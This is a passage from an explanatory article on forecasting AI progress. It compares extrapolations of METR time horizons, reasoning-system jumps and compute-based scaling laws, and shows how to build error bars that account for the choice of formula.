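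Their main reason is METR's estimate of recent progress at Anthropic, not a curve through time horizons. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that the company was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Their own statistical model had given less than a 4% chance of an effect that large by November.

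They also extrapolated several other measures to the point where AI could replace the best researchers:

| What they extrapolated | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's judgement about which research to pursue, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of how much AI adds to their work, as an exponential | Mid-2028 |
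| Their full simulation, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The dates are only about a year and a half apart, but the methods are not independent. Most of them rely on recent information about a single company, and each assumes a shape for the unobserved part of the trend. The full simulation gives the earliest date partly because it includes further speed-ups from automation.

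A measured speed-up in research is better evidence for accelerating growth than a good fit to past horizons, because faster research could cause the acceleration. However, outsiders can't check much of this evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations. The estimate of the speed-up has a wide range, and a value near 1.3 would have been much less surprising.

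Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts of this kind greatly overstate what AI systems can do in real research. By Naam's figures, data from inside OpenAI and Google imply 80% horizons of roughly 12 and 9 minutes on actual work. Naam compares these with 26.7 hours for the leading systems of September 2026, which is more than 100 times as long.

But the 26.7-hour figure is a reconstruction from a general index of benchmark scores. It is about as long as the best 50% horizon that METR measured in November, and an 80% horizon should be much shorter. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon was a tenth of the 50% horizon. A tenth of 27 hours would still be about 13 times the OpenAI figure, so part of the gap is probably real. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply. If so, even a correct curve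 for METR's tasks could give the wrong date for the automation of research.

### When the curves come apart

Suppose that the leading horizon is 27 hours in November 2026 and that the next doubling takes 3.6 months. After that, each doubling could take 10% longer than the one before, the same time, or 10% less:

| Months later | Each doubling 10% longer | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
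|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 83 hours | 86 hours | 90 hours |
| 12 | 219 hours | 272 hours | 389 hours |
| 18 | 515 hours | 864 hours | 2,580 hours |
| 24 | 1,110 hours | 2,740 hours | 37,200 hours |

After six months, the highest figure is 8% above the lowest, a difference far too small to measure. After a year, it is 1.8 times the lowest. That is still less than the uncertainty in a single recent horizon estimate, since the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 on METR's enlarged suite was 2.3 times the estimate. After 18 months, the highest figure is 5 times the lowest, and good measurements could show which curve is closest.

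However, the curves separate at about the point where the measurements become hardest to make, because testers would by then need tasks that take a person between three months and more than a year of full-time work. In January 2026, METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours.

A forecaster can also look for a bend across many systems instead of waiting for one very long horizon. Let c be the coefficient of the squared term when a quadratic describes the number of doublings over time. If n systems are spread evenly over a period of P months, and their horizons scatter around the curve by s doublings, the standard error of c is about

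13.4 × s / (√n × P²)

Observing the same number of systems over twice as long a period makes the standard error of a trend's estimated curvature four times smaller. To get the same improvement within the original period, testers would need 16 times as many systems.

With ten systems a year and a typical scatter of a factor of 1.5, it would take two and a half to three years of data to distinguish, at two standard errors, a constant doubling time from one that shrinks by 10% with each doubling. The faster trend has lasted about that long, so the data may only now be becoming informative. The calculation assumes independent errors, but the same few long tasks affect the horizons of all the strongest systems.

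Clear evidence that the trend is accelerating would not show how it will continue. Both of titotal's curves bend upwards, so the evidence would support both, including the one that never reaches infinity. It would rule out a constant doubling time for the period observed, and a forecaster could use the new slope to predict the next doubling or two. The predicted date for a 125-year horizon would still depend mainly on which of the remaining curves the forecaster chose.

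## Forecasting systems that are trained differently

Anyone who extends the curves compared so far assumes that the next system will resemble earlier ones except in its size or release date. But developers also change the *training regime*, which here covers a system's data, architecture, optimisation, reinforcement learning and use of compute when answering. Small systems give some evidence about large ones because size varies by degrees, but systems that lack a new feature give none about its effects.

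### A column of zeros

Suppose a laboratory has trained three systems with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and they score 100, 110 and 120 on some index. It plans a fourth with 10^24 FLOP and a new training method. To allow for the method, a forecaster could use

score = a + bx + cZ

where x is the logarithm of compute, and Z is 1 for a system trained with the new method and 0 for any other. Z is zero for all three observed systems, so the formula multiplies c by zero in every row. The data determine a and b, but they fit equally well with c at −20, 0 or 50, which give forecasts of 100, 120 and 170. The extrapolation ratio is only 1, and a thousand more systems without the method would not narrow the range.

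Statistical software usually drops such a column or stops with an error. Dropping it is equivalent to setting c to zero, which assumes that the new method has no effect. The forecast is then 120, possibly with a narrow conditional interval. A Bayesian analysis at least makes the assumption about c visible, as a prior. If that prior is independent of the other constants, the data don't change it.

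The method could also change how quickly scores rise with compute, which adds a term dZx. With one system trained this way, we can estimate only the combined effect, c + dx, at that system's level of compute. The fitted formula matches that system's score exactly, so we can't tell from the fit whether the system was unusual. Estimating c and d separately takes at least two such systems with different amounts of compute, and checking the result takes a third.

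### The reasoning systems of 2024

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning system, trained to work through problems before answering. Outside forecasters had no comparable system in their data.

Figures that Kaplan published in December 2026, and that oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) collects in a table, show how much the change mattered. They set each system's pretraining loss beside its score on a general capability index:

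| System | Reasoning system? | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | Yes | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Yes | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o1 have about the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. No formula based on loss alone could have predicted this, because it would have to give both systems the same score. A straight line through the two non-reasoning systems predicts a score of about 128 for o3, which is 21 points below its actual score of 149. On that line, a score of 149 would require a loss of about 0.84.

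Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training and the move to reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. The measurements are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI's held-out sample was small and the company changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The token change could distort comparisons with GPT-4, but probably not the comparison between GPT-4o and o1.

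Pretraining loss is therefore an incomplete guide to what the next system will do, and its advocates accept this. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki, who expects "further transformative capabilities" once the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki doesn't know which capabilities they will be, and adds that developers may not be testing for them. The forecast is precise about loss but leaves almost entirely open how loss will translate into performance.

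### Whether progress sped up

By April 2026 there were enough reasoning systems to estimate the effect of the change. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index that Epoch built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

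The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure, from a single straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. They fitted each curve to the data up to some date, predicted the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They judged the curves mainly by their average error over the following six months. This series of held-out tests is closer to real forecasting than checking which curve passes nearest to all the points.

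Two straight lines, one for reasoning systems and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on ECI, time horizons and mathematics. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast (in the notation above, c and d were both positive). Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate.

The result is a convincing description of what happened, but it would not have helped anyone before September 2024. The researchers fitted each curve without the later results, but they included a curve with that split because they already knew that reasoning systems had arrived. A forecaster in early 2024 could have written the same formula but would have had no data for the second line.

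The label "reasoning" also covers several changes. Epoch notes that within a few months, developers began using more compute for answers, relied more on reinforcement learning and had systems write out their reasoning. If a forecasting model represents these changes as three variables that switch from 0 to 1 together, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients. That sum is enough to forecast another system with all three changes, but it is little help in forecasting one with much more reinforcement learning and no more compute for answers.

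Progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up, and a single straight line predicted it best. The benchmark gives systems only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that developers had not focused on in reinforcement learning. But only about a year of its data came from before reasoning systems, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

Epoch's caution about the other three measures is important for forecasts of wider ability because those measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks are the easiest to use for reinforcement learning, and developers have deliberately targeted them. The coefficient for reasoning could be much smaller on work that is hard to check.

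### Compute as a predictor when methods change

Forecasts based on training compute have a similar problem, because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes software progress as a shift in the curve that relates compute to capability. If a new method needs 1/f of the compute to reach the same level, then training with compute C is like training with f × C under the old method, and f × C is called the *effective compute*.

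One well-known estimate, by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, is that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. This is about 2.5-fold a year. Over a similar period, the compute used for notable systems grew about 4.1-fold a year. A forecaster who fits capability to compute alone, using systems from different years, credits compute with both trends. With these figures, the fitted effect of compute is 1.64 times too large on a log scale:

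(ln 4.1 + ln 2.5) / ln 4.1 ≈ 1.64

If a laboratory used ten times the compute with no change in methods, the forecast would assume a 44-fold increase in effective compute. If it instead found better methods and kept its compute the same, the forecast would assume no improvement.

The second of these errors seems to have become more serious. In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, although compute was still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Most of the Claude systems that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP, though a few could have used more. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that this figure includes training after pretraining.

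IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports a statement by Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute these systems used. Their forecasts therefore relied on compute estimates that were too high, as well as leaving out a variable. Laws that regulate systems above a compute threshold depend on the same link between compute and ability. McCandlish warns that a threshold of 10^26 FLOP can miss capable systems, and Anthropic now recommends 10^25.

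Forecasts can account for better algorithms by adding a constant yearly gain, but estimates of that gain vary widely. Parker Whitfill has argued that the 22,000-fold figure could be ten times too high, which would reduce the gain to about 2-fold a year. *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a 60-fold yearly gain for developers catching up with an existing level of capability. A critic replied that this estimate relies on starting points such as Grok 3, which many people believe used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Catching up with an inefficient system is easier than improving on the most efficient one, so the two kinds of estimate measure different kinds of progress.

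A formula that assumes a constant gain may also be wrong. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small systems to compare the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target loss and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The researchers' extrapolation to 2017 compute levels gave about 77 times as much. Measuring only at the easy target would have underestimated the Transformer's advantage at those levels about tenfold.

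Small trials can therefore replace the column of zeros with real data, but most of the forecast can still come from a formula. The trials measure c, but the forecast also needs d, the change in the method's effect as compute grows. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a method reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months, which would keep each extrapolation short.

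Combining innovations causes further forecasting errors. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains from the changes they had tested, including the move from LSTM to Transformer, and got a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain from using all the changes together was 7.9-fold. A forecaster who has data on every method separately still has no data on a new combination of them.

Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by 2023. On a log scale, 88% of it came from the move to Transformers and a better split of compute between parameters and text, and the value of both changes depends on how much compute is used. If they are right, much of what looks like steady progress happened because companies kept buying more compute, and progress would slow if they stopped. But their own experiments used systems of at most 29 million parameters and a fixed floor of 1.9, so the 2023 figure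 is a very long extrapolation. They studied pretraining up to 2023, so their result doesn't conflict with Kaplan's statement about more recent systems.

### A change of data that researchers predicted well

Some changes in training are much easier to forecast. *InfoLaw* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) predicted the effect of changing the mixture of training text. Good text is scarce, so a developer who wants more of it in the mixture has to repeat it, and the system learns less from each repetition. An ordinary scaling law in compute ignores this. When Liu and colleagues fitted one to systems with 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters, it overestimated how well larger systems would perform.

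Their alternative adds up the information a system gains from each band of text quality:

information = sum over bands of f × M × log(K) × (1 − e^(−λR / log K))

loss = 3.74 × information^(−0.044)

K is the total number of training tokens, M is the number of different tokens from the band, and R is the average number of times the system sees each of those tokens. The value of a token, f, falls by about 60% from each band to the next. λ describes how quickly a system learns from repeated text, and it rises with the system's size.

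The researchers fitted the formula to 27 runs, with nine sizes and three mixtures, and tested it on two other preset mixtures:

| Share of tokens from the best 5% of text | Average repetitions of that text | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | Fitting |
| 66% | 13 | Testing |
| 48% | 10 | Fitting |
| 38% | 8 | Testing |
| 24% | 5 | Fitting |

They also tested 25 random mixtures at 1.2 billion parameters and trained systems of up to 7 billion parameters on 425 billion tokens, using roughly 25 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The average error over all the unseen cases was 0.15%, and the largest was 0.96%.

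This is a good result for a change in both mixture and size, and it was possible because mixtures vary continuously. In both preset test mixtures, the share of the best text lies between shares that the researchers had already tried. The full mixtures are slightly outside the convex hull of the three mixtures already tried, which form only a thin triangle. A forecast about a new training method can't rely on similar cases that have already been tested, since no existing system was, for example, 40% of the way from GPT-4o to o1.

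The small average error also makes the formula look better at choosing mixtures than it is. Among the 25 random mixtures, the correlation between predicted and measured loss was 0.76, so the predictions accounted for a little over half of the variation. The losses were close together, so an error of 0.15% can change which mixture looks best.

All 27 runs in InfoLaw used the same degree of *overtraining*, meaning that each system was smaller than the best size for its compute and trained on more text, by a factor of 1.9 in each case. When Liu and colleagues increased the factor to 5, the results fell on a nearly parallel curve with a different intercept. They say this shift still needs a theoretical explanation. The size of the shift could not be estimated from the 27 runs, but since overtraining varies by degrees, runs at a few other values would be enough to estimate it.

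Developers can sometimes introduce a new method gradually in the same way. They can start with a small amount of reinforcement learning or short reasoning and then increase it, which gives a forecaster a trend to extrapolate. Outsiders who see only the finished systems usually don't get those intermediate results.

### From one kind of work to another

The kind of task can also be the same in every row of the data. METR's main suite consists mostly of software work, so a trend fitted to it doesn't establish the time horizon for other kinds of work.

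METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated time horizons from nine existing benchmarks. For software, mathematics competitions and science questions, the leading systems had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use, such as operating a desktop with a mouse, were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. That gap equals 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at four months per doubling.

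If the growth rates stay similar, a forecaster can predict progress in computer use by shifting the software trend two years later. This doesn't work for Tesla's self-driving software, which improved much more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. It also doesn't work for video understanding, where longer videos were hardly any harder for AI systems, so a time horizon had little meaning.

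The estimates for computer use are also rough. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed the S-curve was as steep as in its software suite, and it warned of large errors when the horizon is far from the benchmark's typical task length. Part of the gap could come from poor tools, since one benchmark's developers attributed 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better tools could close that part suddenly, without any sign of this in the earlier trend. The gap can be even wider for physical work. In January 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at only about 2 minutes.

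Performance can also differ greatly within a single occupation. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its November follow-up gave data on its researchers' own work. Agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that take people two to four hours, as The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs trained systems.

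METR's November horizon of 27 hours would suggest better results. A system with that horizon should pass 84 to 90% of tasks lasting two to four hours, if its success rate falls with task length at the average steepness on METR's original suite (0.6 per doubling). A success rate of 46% on three-hour tasks corresponds to a horizon of about 2.5 hours, an 11-fold gap. The comparison is loose because the tasks, systems and standards for success all differ. METR's tasks are self-contained, whereas a researcher's work depends on a large existing codebase and on knowing what colleagues have tried. But the gap is nearly three and a half doublings, or about a year of progress at the recent rate, which is large enough that forecasts about research should start from research data.

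General indexes can hide these differences. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-6 Astra had the highest ECI score, 166, in September 2026, and led on benchmarks for mathematics but not for software engineering.

### Reasoning from first principles

If trends provide no evidence about a task that no system can yet do, a forecaster could ignore them and estimate how hard the task is. Erdil (2025) argues for this approach in *What AI can currently do is not the story*. Erdil accepts that trends are often the better guide to tasks AI systems already do with some competence, but for other tasks prefers to reason from the human brain's use of computation and data.

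Erdil's best evidence is a series of forecasts by people who considered the methods of their day and assumed that methods they had not seen would have no effect. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne expected computers to do best at tasks where a programmer could write rules for every contingency. Economists later thought of AI as a way to make prediction cheap, shortly before systems began to write text and code. The AI researcher Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could and could not do left out programming, mathematics and image generation.

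Erdil's own estimate starts from the observation that AI developers already have about as much computing power and data as a brain needs, but lack an equally good learning algorithm. Evolution found one using at most 10^45 FLOP. People have probably used 10^26 to 10^30 FLOP so far, and Erdil assumes that the total needed to find another is equally likely to fall anywhere between that amount and 10^45 on a log scale. The total used should grow 1,000-fold by 2030, which covers 3 of the remaining 15 to 19 factors of ten. This gives a 16 to 20% chance of finding such an algorithm by then. Erdil rounds this to 20%, then halves it to 10% to allow for errors in the reasoning.

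But this calculation also depends on its formula, which assumes an even spread on a log scale. No observation supports that assumption over another. Starting from 10^30, lowering the upper limit from 10^45 to 10^35 would raise the chance from 20% to 60%. The 1,000-fold growth in computation is an ordinary trend forecast. Erdil adds that developers could make up for a worse algorithm with more compute, so the true chance should be well above 10%, but doesn't say by how much.

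Erdil's argument also implies that AI should become good at scientific reasoning relatively early, because evolution had little time to make people efficient at it, and at perception and movement later. METR's results four months later fit this order, with long time horizons for science and mathematics and short ones for computer use. They support the argument only mildly, since much of this pattern was already visible when Erdil wrote.

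Trends fitted to near-zero scores fail, as Erdil says, but they don't always underestimate progress. In van Adrichem and colleagues' tests, some greatly overestimated it. Giving the small systems hints led to much better forecasts, without any theory of the brain. When a forecaster can make a task gradually easier, taking new measurements seems better than reasoning from first principles.

When AI systems have not had even partial success at a task, Erdil's approach is a useful check on the assumption that they will never do it. It is much less useful for predicting when they will succeed. In 2023, the example of the human brain gave a good reason to expect that AI systems would eventually solve harder mathematics problems, but no reason to expect a 15-point jump on a capability index in September 2024.

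## Building error bars that include the choice of formula

A forecaster who has compared several formulas still has to combine them into one range. The methods for doing this differ mainly in the strength of their assumptions about the true curve, and weaker assumptions generally give wider ranges. A convenient test case is the pair of loss curves that match at both training runs but give forecasts of 1.83 and 1.46 at a compute of 1,000,000.

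### Refitting one formula

A bootstrap refits one formula to thousands of random redraws of the runs and takes the middle 95% of the resulting forecasts as its interval. When the runs form a small planned grid, a redraw can leave out a whole row. *M3* (2026), a paper on an AI system for financial-market data, avoids this by resampling errors instead of runs. The researchers fitted a scaling law to 20 losses, one for each combination of five system sizes and four amounts of data. They then added randomly chosen fitting errors to the fitted losses and refitted the law, repeating this 2,000 times. The 95% interval for the law's floor ran from 4.97 to 5.56. They warn that the interval assumes the scaling law has the right form, and that with one run per combination it can't capture how much repeated runs would vary.

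More runs make a bootstrap interval narrower even if the formula is wrong. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant and Liu fitted the Chinchilla law to Farseer, a public collection of about 400 language-model runs. The typical error on the fitted runs was 0.9%, and it hardly changed between bootstrap refits. But when they set aside the 10% of runs that used the most compute and refitted the law to the rest, the typical error on the runs they had set aside was 2.2%.

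### Averaging over formulas

A forecaster who doesn't trust any single formula can average several. Each formula k needs a forecast fₖ, a standard error sₖ and a weight wₖ, and the weights must add up to 1. If f̄ is the weighted average of the forecasts, then

total variance = Σ wₖsₖ² + Σ wₖ(fₖ − f̄)²

Here Σ wₖsₖ² is the weighted average of the variances within each formula, which a bootstrap can estimate. The term Σ wₖ(fₖ − f̄)² is the variance between the formulas' predictions, which a bootstrap of one formula leaves out.

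Suppose the two loss curves have equal weights and each forecast has a standard error of 0.05. The average forecast is 1.645. The variance within the formulas is 0.05², or 0.0025. Each forecast is 0.185 from the average, so the variance between them is 0.185², or 0.0342. The total variance is 0.0367, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.19, nearly four times the 0.05 for either formula alone.

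The combined distribution has two separate peaks, and its average, 1.645, lies in the gap between them, 3.7 standard errors from each forecast. Reporting the result as 1.645 plus or minus two standard deviations would therefore be a mistake. The range that leaves 2.5% of the probability at each end is 1.38 to 1.91, but values near the middle of it are very unlikely. A reader would learn more from the two forecasts and their weights than from the average.

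The width of the error bars depends heavily on the weights given to the formulas. If two formulas' forecasts differ by d, the variance between them is w(1 − w)d², where w is the weight on one of them. Changing the weights from 50:50 to 90:10 reduces the total standard deviation to 0.12, and 99:1 reduces it to 0.06, almost the same as the standard deviation conditional on a single formula.

Analysts usually set the weights by past fit, giving more weight to formulas that made the observed data more probable. In the example, both curves pass exactly through both runs, so the fit doesn't change the forecaster's starting weights. More data near the existing runs may not help much. For instance, the curves with floors of 1.4 and 1.7 give forecasts of 1.70 and 1.83. If a third run at compute 10 landed exactly on the curve with the higher floor, and the noise in each run had a standard deviation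 of 0.0082, equal weights would shift only to about two to one in favor of that curve.

With many observations, the opposite problem appears, because small differences in fit add up and the weights depend exponentially on their sum. The scores of Moss's four trends in time horizons differed by at most about 6 points on a logarithmic scale. Converting those scores directly into weights could give the best trend 400 times the weight of the worst, even though all four had the same average error and their forecasts were years apart.

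A formula can also win clearly within the data and then lose outside it. Bryant and Liu proposed a new scaling law that allows for repeated text and for overfitting, which happens when a system is too large for its data and memorises instead of learning general patterns. They compared it with older laws on runs trained on TinyStories, the collection of short AI-written stories. The errors below are typical differences in the natural logarithm of the loss, so 0.08 is about 8%:

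| Formula | Fitted runs | Runs left out at random | Left-out runs with the most compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Liu's law | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.183 |
| Muennighoff's law for repeated text | 0.085 | 0.084 | 0.079 |
| Chinchilla law | 0.137 | 0.138 | 0.167 |
| Farseer law | 0.261 | 0.258 | 0.127 |

Weights based on either of the first two columns would favour the law that did worst of these four on the high-compute runs. This dataset was an exception. On the other eight, the new law had a smaller median error on the high-compute runs than any rival formula. Past fit is therefore worth using, but a forecaster who has only the fitted runs can't know whether their dataset is an exception.

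The error bars also depend on which formulas the forecaster lists. Suppose the forecaster replaces the curve whose floor is 1.7 with three similar curves, whose floors are 1.6, 1.7 and 1.77, and gives all four formulas now on the list equal weight. The average moves from 1.65 to 1.73 and the standard deviation falls from 0.19 to 0.17, even though there is no new data about the system. The forecaster can avoid this by assigning one weight to each family of similar formulas and dividing it among them.

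Weighting the formulas gives no probability to one that nobody proposed, because the weights on the listed formulas add up to 1. In Mlodozeniec and Frei's artificial example, where the true curve was two joined power laws, averaging all the good single-power-law fits would have missed the true loss, because they were all too high.

### The range of all acceptable fits

An *envelope* is the range from the lowest to the highest forecast that any acceptable fit can give. To find it, the forecaster first chooses a family of formulas and a rule for what counts as an acceptable fit. The range uses no weights and has no probabilities attached.

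Suppose again that a third run in the example, at compute 10, landed on the curve with a floor of 1.7, and let the fitted floor take any value. If every run has noise of 0.0082 and we accept any fit that misses the third run by at most two standard errors, the floor can be anywhere from about 1.05 to 1.93, and the forecasts at compute 1,000,000 range from 1.61 to 1.97. The pure power law, which forecast 1.46, no longer qualifies because it misses the third run by more than two standard errors.

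A stricter rule of one standard error gives 1.73 to 1.90, less than half the width. The forecaster should therefore state the rule with the range, and preferably choose the rule before seeing the forecasts. The envelope can also widen when somebody adds a formula, and one strange formula that happens to fit can set the upper or lower limit. The envelope is therefore useful for finding out which assumption matters most, but a poor basis for a decision that needs probabilities.

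### Bounds without a formula

A forecaster can also drop the formulas and assume only that more compute never makes the loss worse. The loss at compute 1,000,000 is then at most 2.2, the loss of the larger run. Loss can't be below zero, so the range is 0 to 2.2.

The range narrows if we also assume that the curve keeps getting flatter on a log scale. From compute 100 onwards, the loss can then never fall faster than its average rate between the two runs, which was 0.25 per tenfold increase in compute. Four more tenfold increases lower it by at most 1.0, so the range is 1.2 to 2.2. Any curve that falls and keeps flattening must stay inside this range, whatever its formula.

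The same method works for trends over time. If the leading time horizon of 27 hours never shrinks and never doubles faster than once every two months, it will be between 27 and 1,728 hours a year later. Assuming instead that each doubling takes 10% more or 10% less time than the last gave 219 to 389 hours.

These ranges are often too wide to help with a decision, and their assumptions can still fail. Loss doesn't always fall as systems grow. Bryant and Liu point out that with a fixed amount of text, a system can become so large that overfitting raises its loss on new text. Loss curves don't always flatten, either. The pretraining losses that OpenAI published fell about seven times as fast after February 2026 as before, so a slope limit based on the earlier years would have failed.

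### Bayesian and neural-network methods

Researchers first tried to automate the choice of formula for *learning curves*, which show how one system improves during training. Developers extrapolate these curves to stop unpromising runs early. The same methods work for scaling laws, where each point is a separate system or a different amount of training data.

A Bayesian forecast begins with a prior, the forecaster's initial range for each constant in the formula. A computer draws many sets of constants, favouring those that fit both the prior and the observations, and calculates a forecast from each set. The spread of these forecasts is the error bar. With a single formula, the error bar is still valid only if that formula is right, so the prior should cover formulas with different shapes as well as different constants.

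Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, did this with a neural network. They wrote a program that generates artificial scaling curves. Some fall smoothly, some fall with up to three sudden changes of slope, and some fall, rise and fall again, a pattern called double descent. They trained the network on 1.6 million of these curves to predict the rest of each curve from its early part. Given the first points of a real curve, the network produces a probability distribution for each later point in a single step.

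On image-recognition curves, the network's typical error in the logarithm of performance was 0.028, compared with 0.041 for the best single formula. The error bars differed most in quality on real curves with double descent. Lee and colleagues scored them by the average logarithm of the probability density each method assigned to the true values, so higher is better. The network scored 2.6, while a Bayesian fit of a simple power law scored about −10.6 because it assigned very little probability to the curve changing shape.

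The choice of artificial curves accounts for much of this. When Lee and colleagues trained the network on only one kind of smoothly falling curve, its score on double descent was −1.7. The score rose to 2.6 when they added another falling formula, changes of slope and rising sections. The rising sections made predictions slightly worse for language tasks, whose curves were simpler, raising the typical error from 0.015 to 0.019.

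In the training examples drawn from this prior, a curve that was falling at the end of the visible part hardly ever changed course afterwards. Lee and colleagues chose this deliberately. They argue that unexpected breaks are too hard to predict because "almost anything could happen", and that allowing for them would make the error bars too wide and the predictions worse. That is sensible for a method judged by its average accuracy. But the loss curves that developers extrapolate are nearly always falling, so the network's narrow error bars rest on the assumption that the current trend will last. In one of the published examples, a falling curve turned upwards just after the visible part, and the network missed it.

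For benchmark scores, *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) describes each system by four hidden abilities and estimates how these grow with scale. Its statistical model was fitted to two public leaderboards, and nearly all of the 95% intervals contained the observed scores. The intervals were wide mainly because similar systems get different scores; uncertainty in the constants contributed much less. Intervals are an advantage over methods that give only a single number, but we can't tell from the leaderboards how much wider they should be for a kind of system that the leaderboards don't include.

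### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* bases the interval on a formula's measured errors, without needing to explain them. The forecaster fits the formula to some of the data, uses it to predict cases left out of the fit, and makes the interval wide enough to have covered most of those cases.

Suppose the forecaster has 19 such errors and the new case is *exchangeable* with them, meaning that nothing about it makes its error likely to be larger or smaller than theirs. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1st to 20th. It has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest, so an interval that extends above and below the forecast by the largest past error will cover the new result 95% of the time, even if the formula is wrong.

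A 95% interval based on errors from randomly held-out systems isn't reliable for a system larger than all the others, because we already know that system is unusual. If errors grow steadily with distance from the data, the newest and largest system will always have the largest error, and the interval will never cover it. The TinyStories runs are a milder example. Bryant and Liu's law had a typical error of 0.076 on runs left out at random and 0.183 on those with the most compute, so an interval based on the random runs would have been less than half as wide as it needed to be.

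Bryant and Liu therefore collect the errors from extrapolations. They sort the runs by compute, fit the formula to the lowest 40%, and predict the rest. They repeat this, raising the cut-off by five percentage points each time, until the cut-off passes 85%. Then they pool all the errors and choose limits that leave 5% of them outside at each end. This gives an asymmetric 90% interval, which is useful when a formula tends to be wrong in one direction.

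### Calibrating by extrapolation ratio

Pooling all the errors mixes short extrapolations with long ones. A forecaster can avoid this by recording the extrapolation ratio with each error and using only the errors whose ratio matches that of the real forecast.

As an invented example, a laboratory has trained systems with 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and wants to forecast the loss of one with 10^24. It fits its formula to the smaller systems at three cut-offs and compares the predictions with the losses it has already measured. A plus sign means that the prediction was too high:

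| Largest run in the fit | Error at 10 times the compute | Error at 100 times | Error at 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 FLOP | +0.8% | +2.1% | +4.0% |
| 10^20 FLOP | +0.5% | +1.4% | |
| 10^21 FLOP | −0.3% | | |

The real forecast has a ratio of 100, and the typical error at that ratio was about 1.8%. If the predicted loss is 2.0, the laboratory should use a standard error of about 0.036. A bootstrap within the Chinchilla law would give a standard error closer to 0.012 at that ratio. Both errors at 100 times were positive, so the true loss may well be below the prediction, but two errors are weak evidence for correcting it.

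The table has three errors at a ratio of 10 but only one at 1,000, so there is less evidence at the larger ratios, where forecasters need it most. It has no entry for a ratio of 10,000, so the laboratory would have to extrapolate how the errors grow, which needs another formula. The early cut-offs may also exaggerate the errors a little, because they leave fewer and smaller runs to fit.

To measure the error in a trend over time, the forecaster fits it to older systems and records how the error in predicting newer ones changes with the number of months ahead. Extending METR's seven-month doubling time from March 2025 gave a time horizon that was too low by a factor of about four after 20 months. Someone extending a time-horizon trend by 20 months now could reasonably allow for an error of about a factor of four in either direction.

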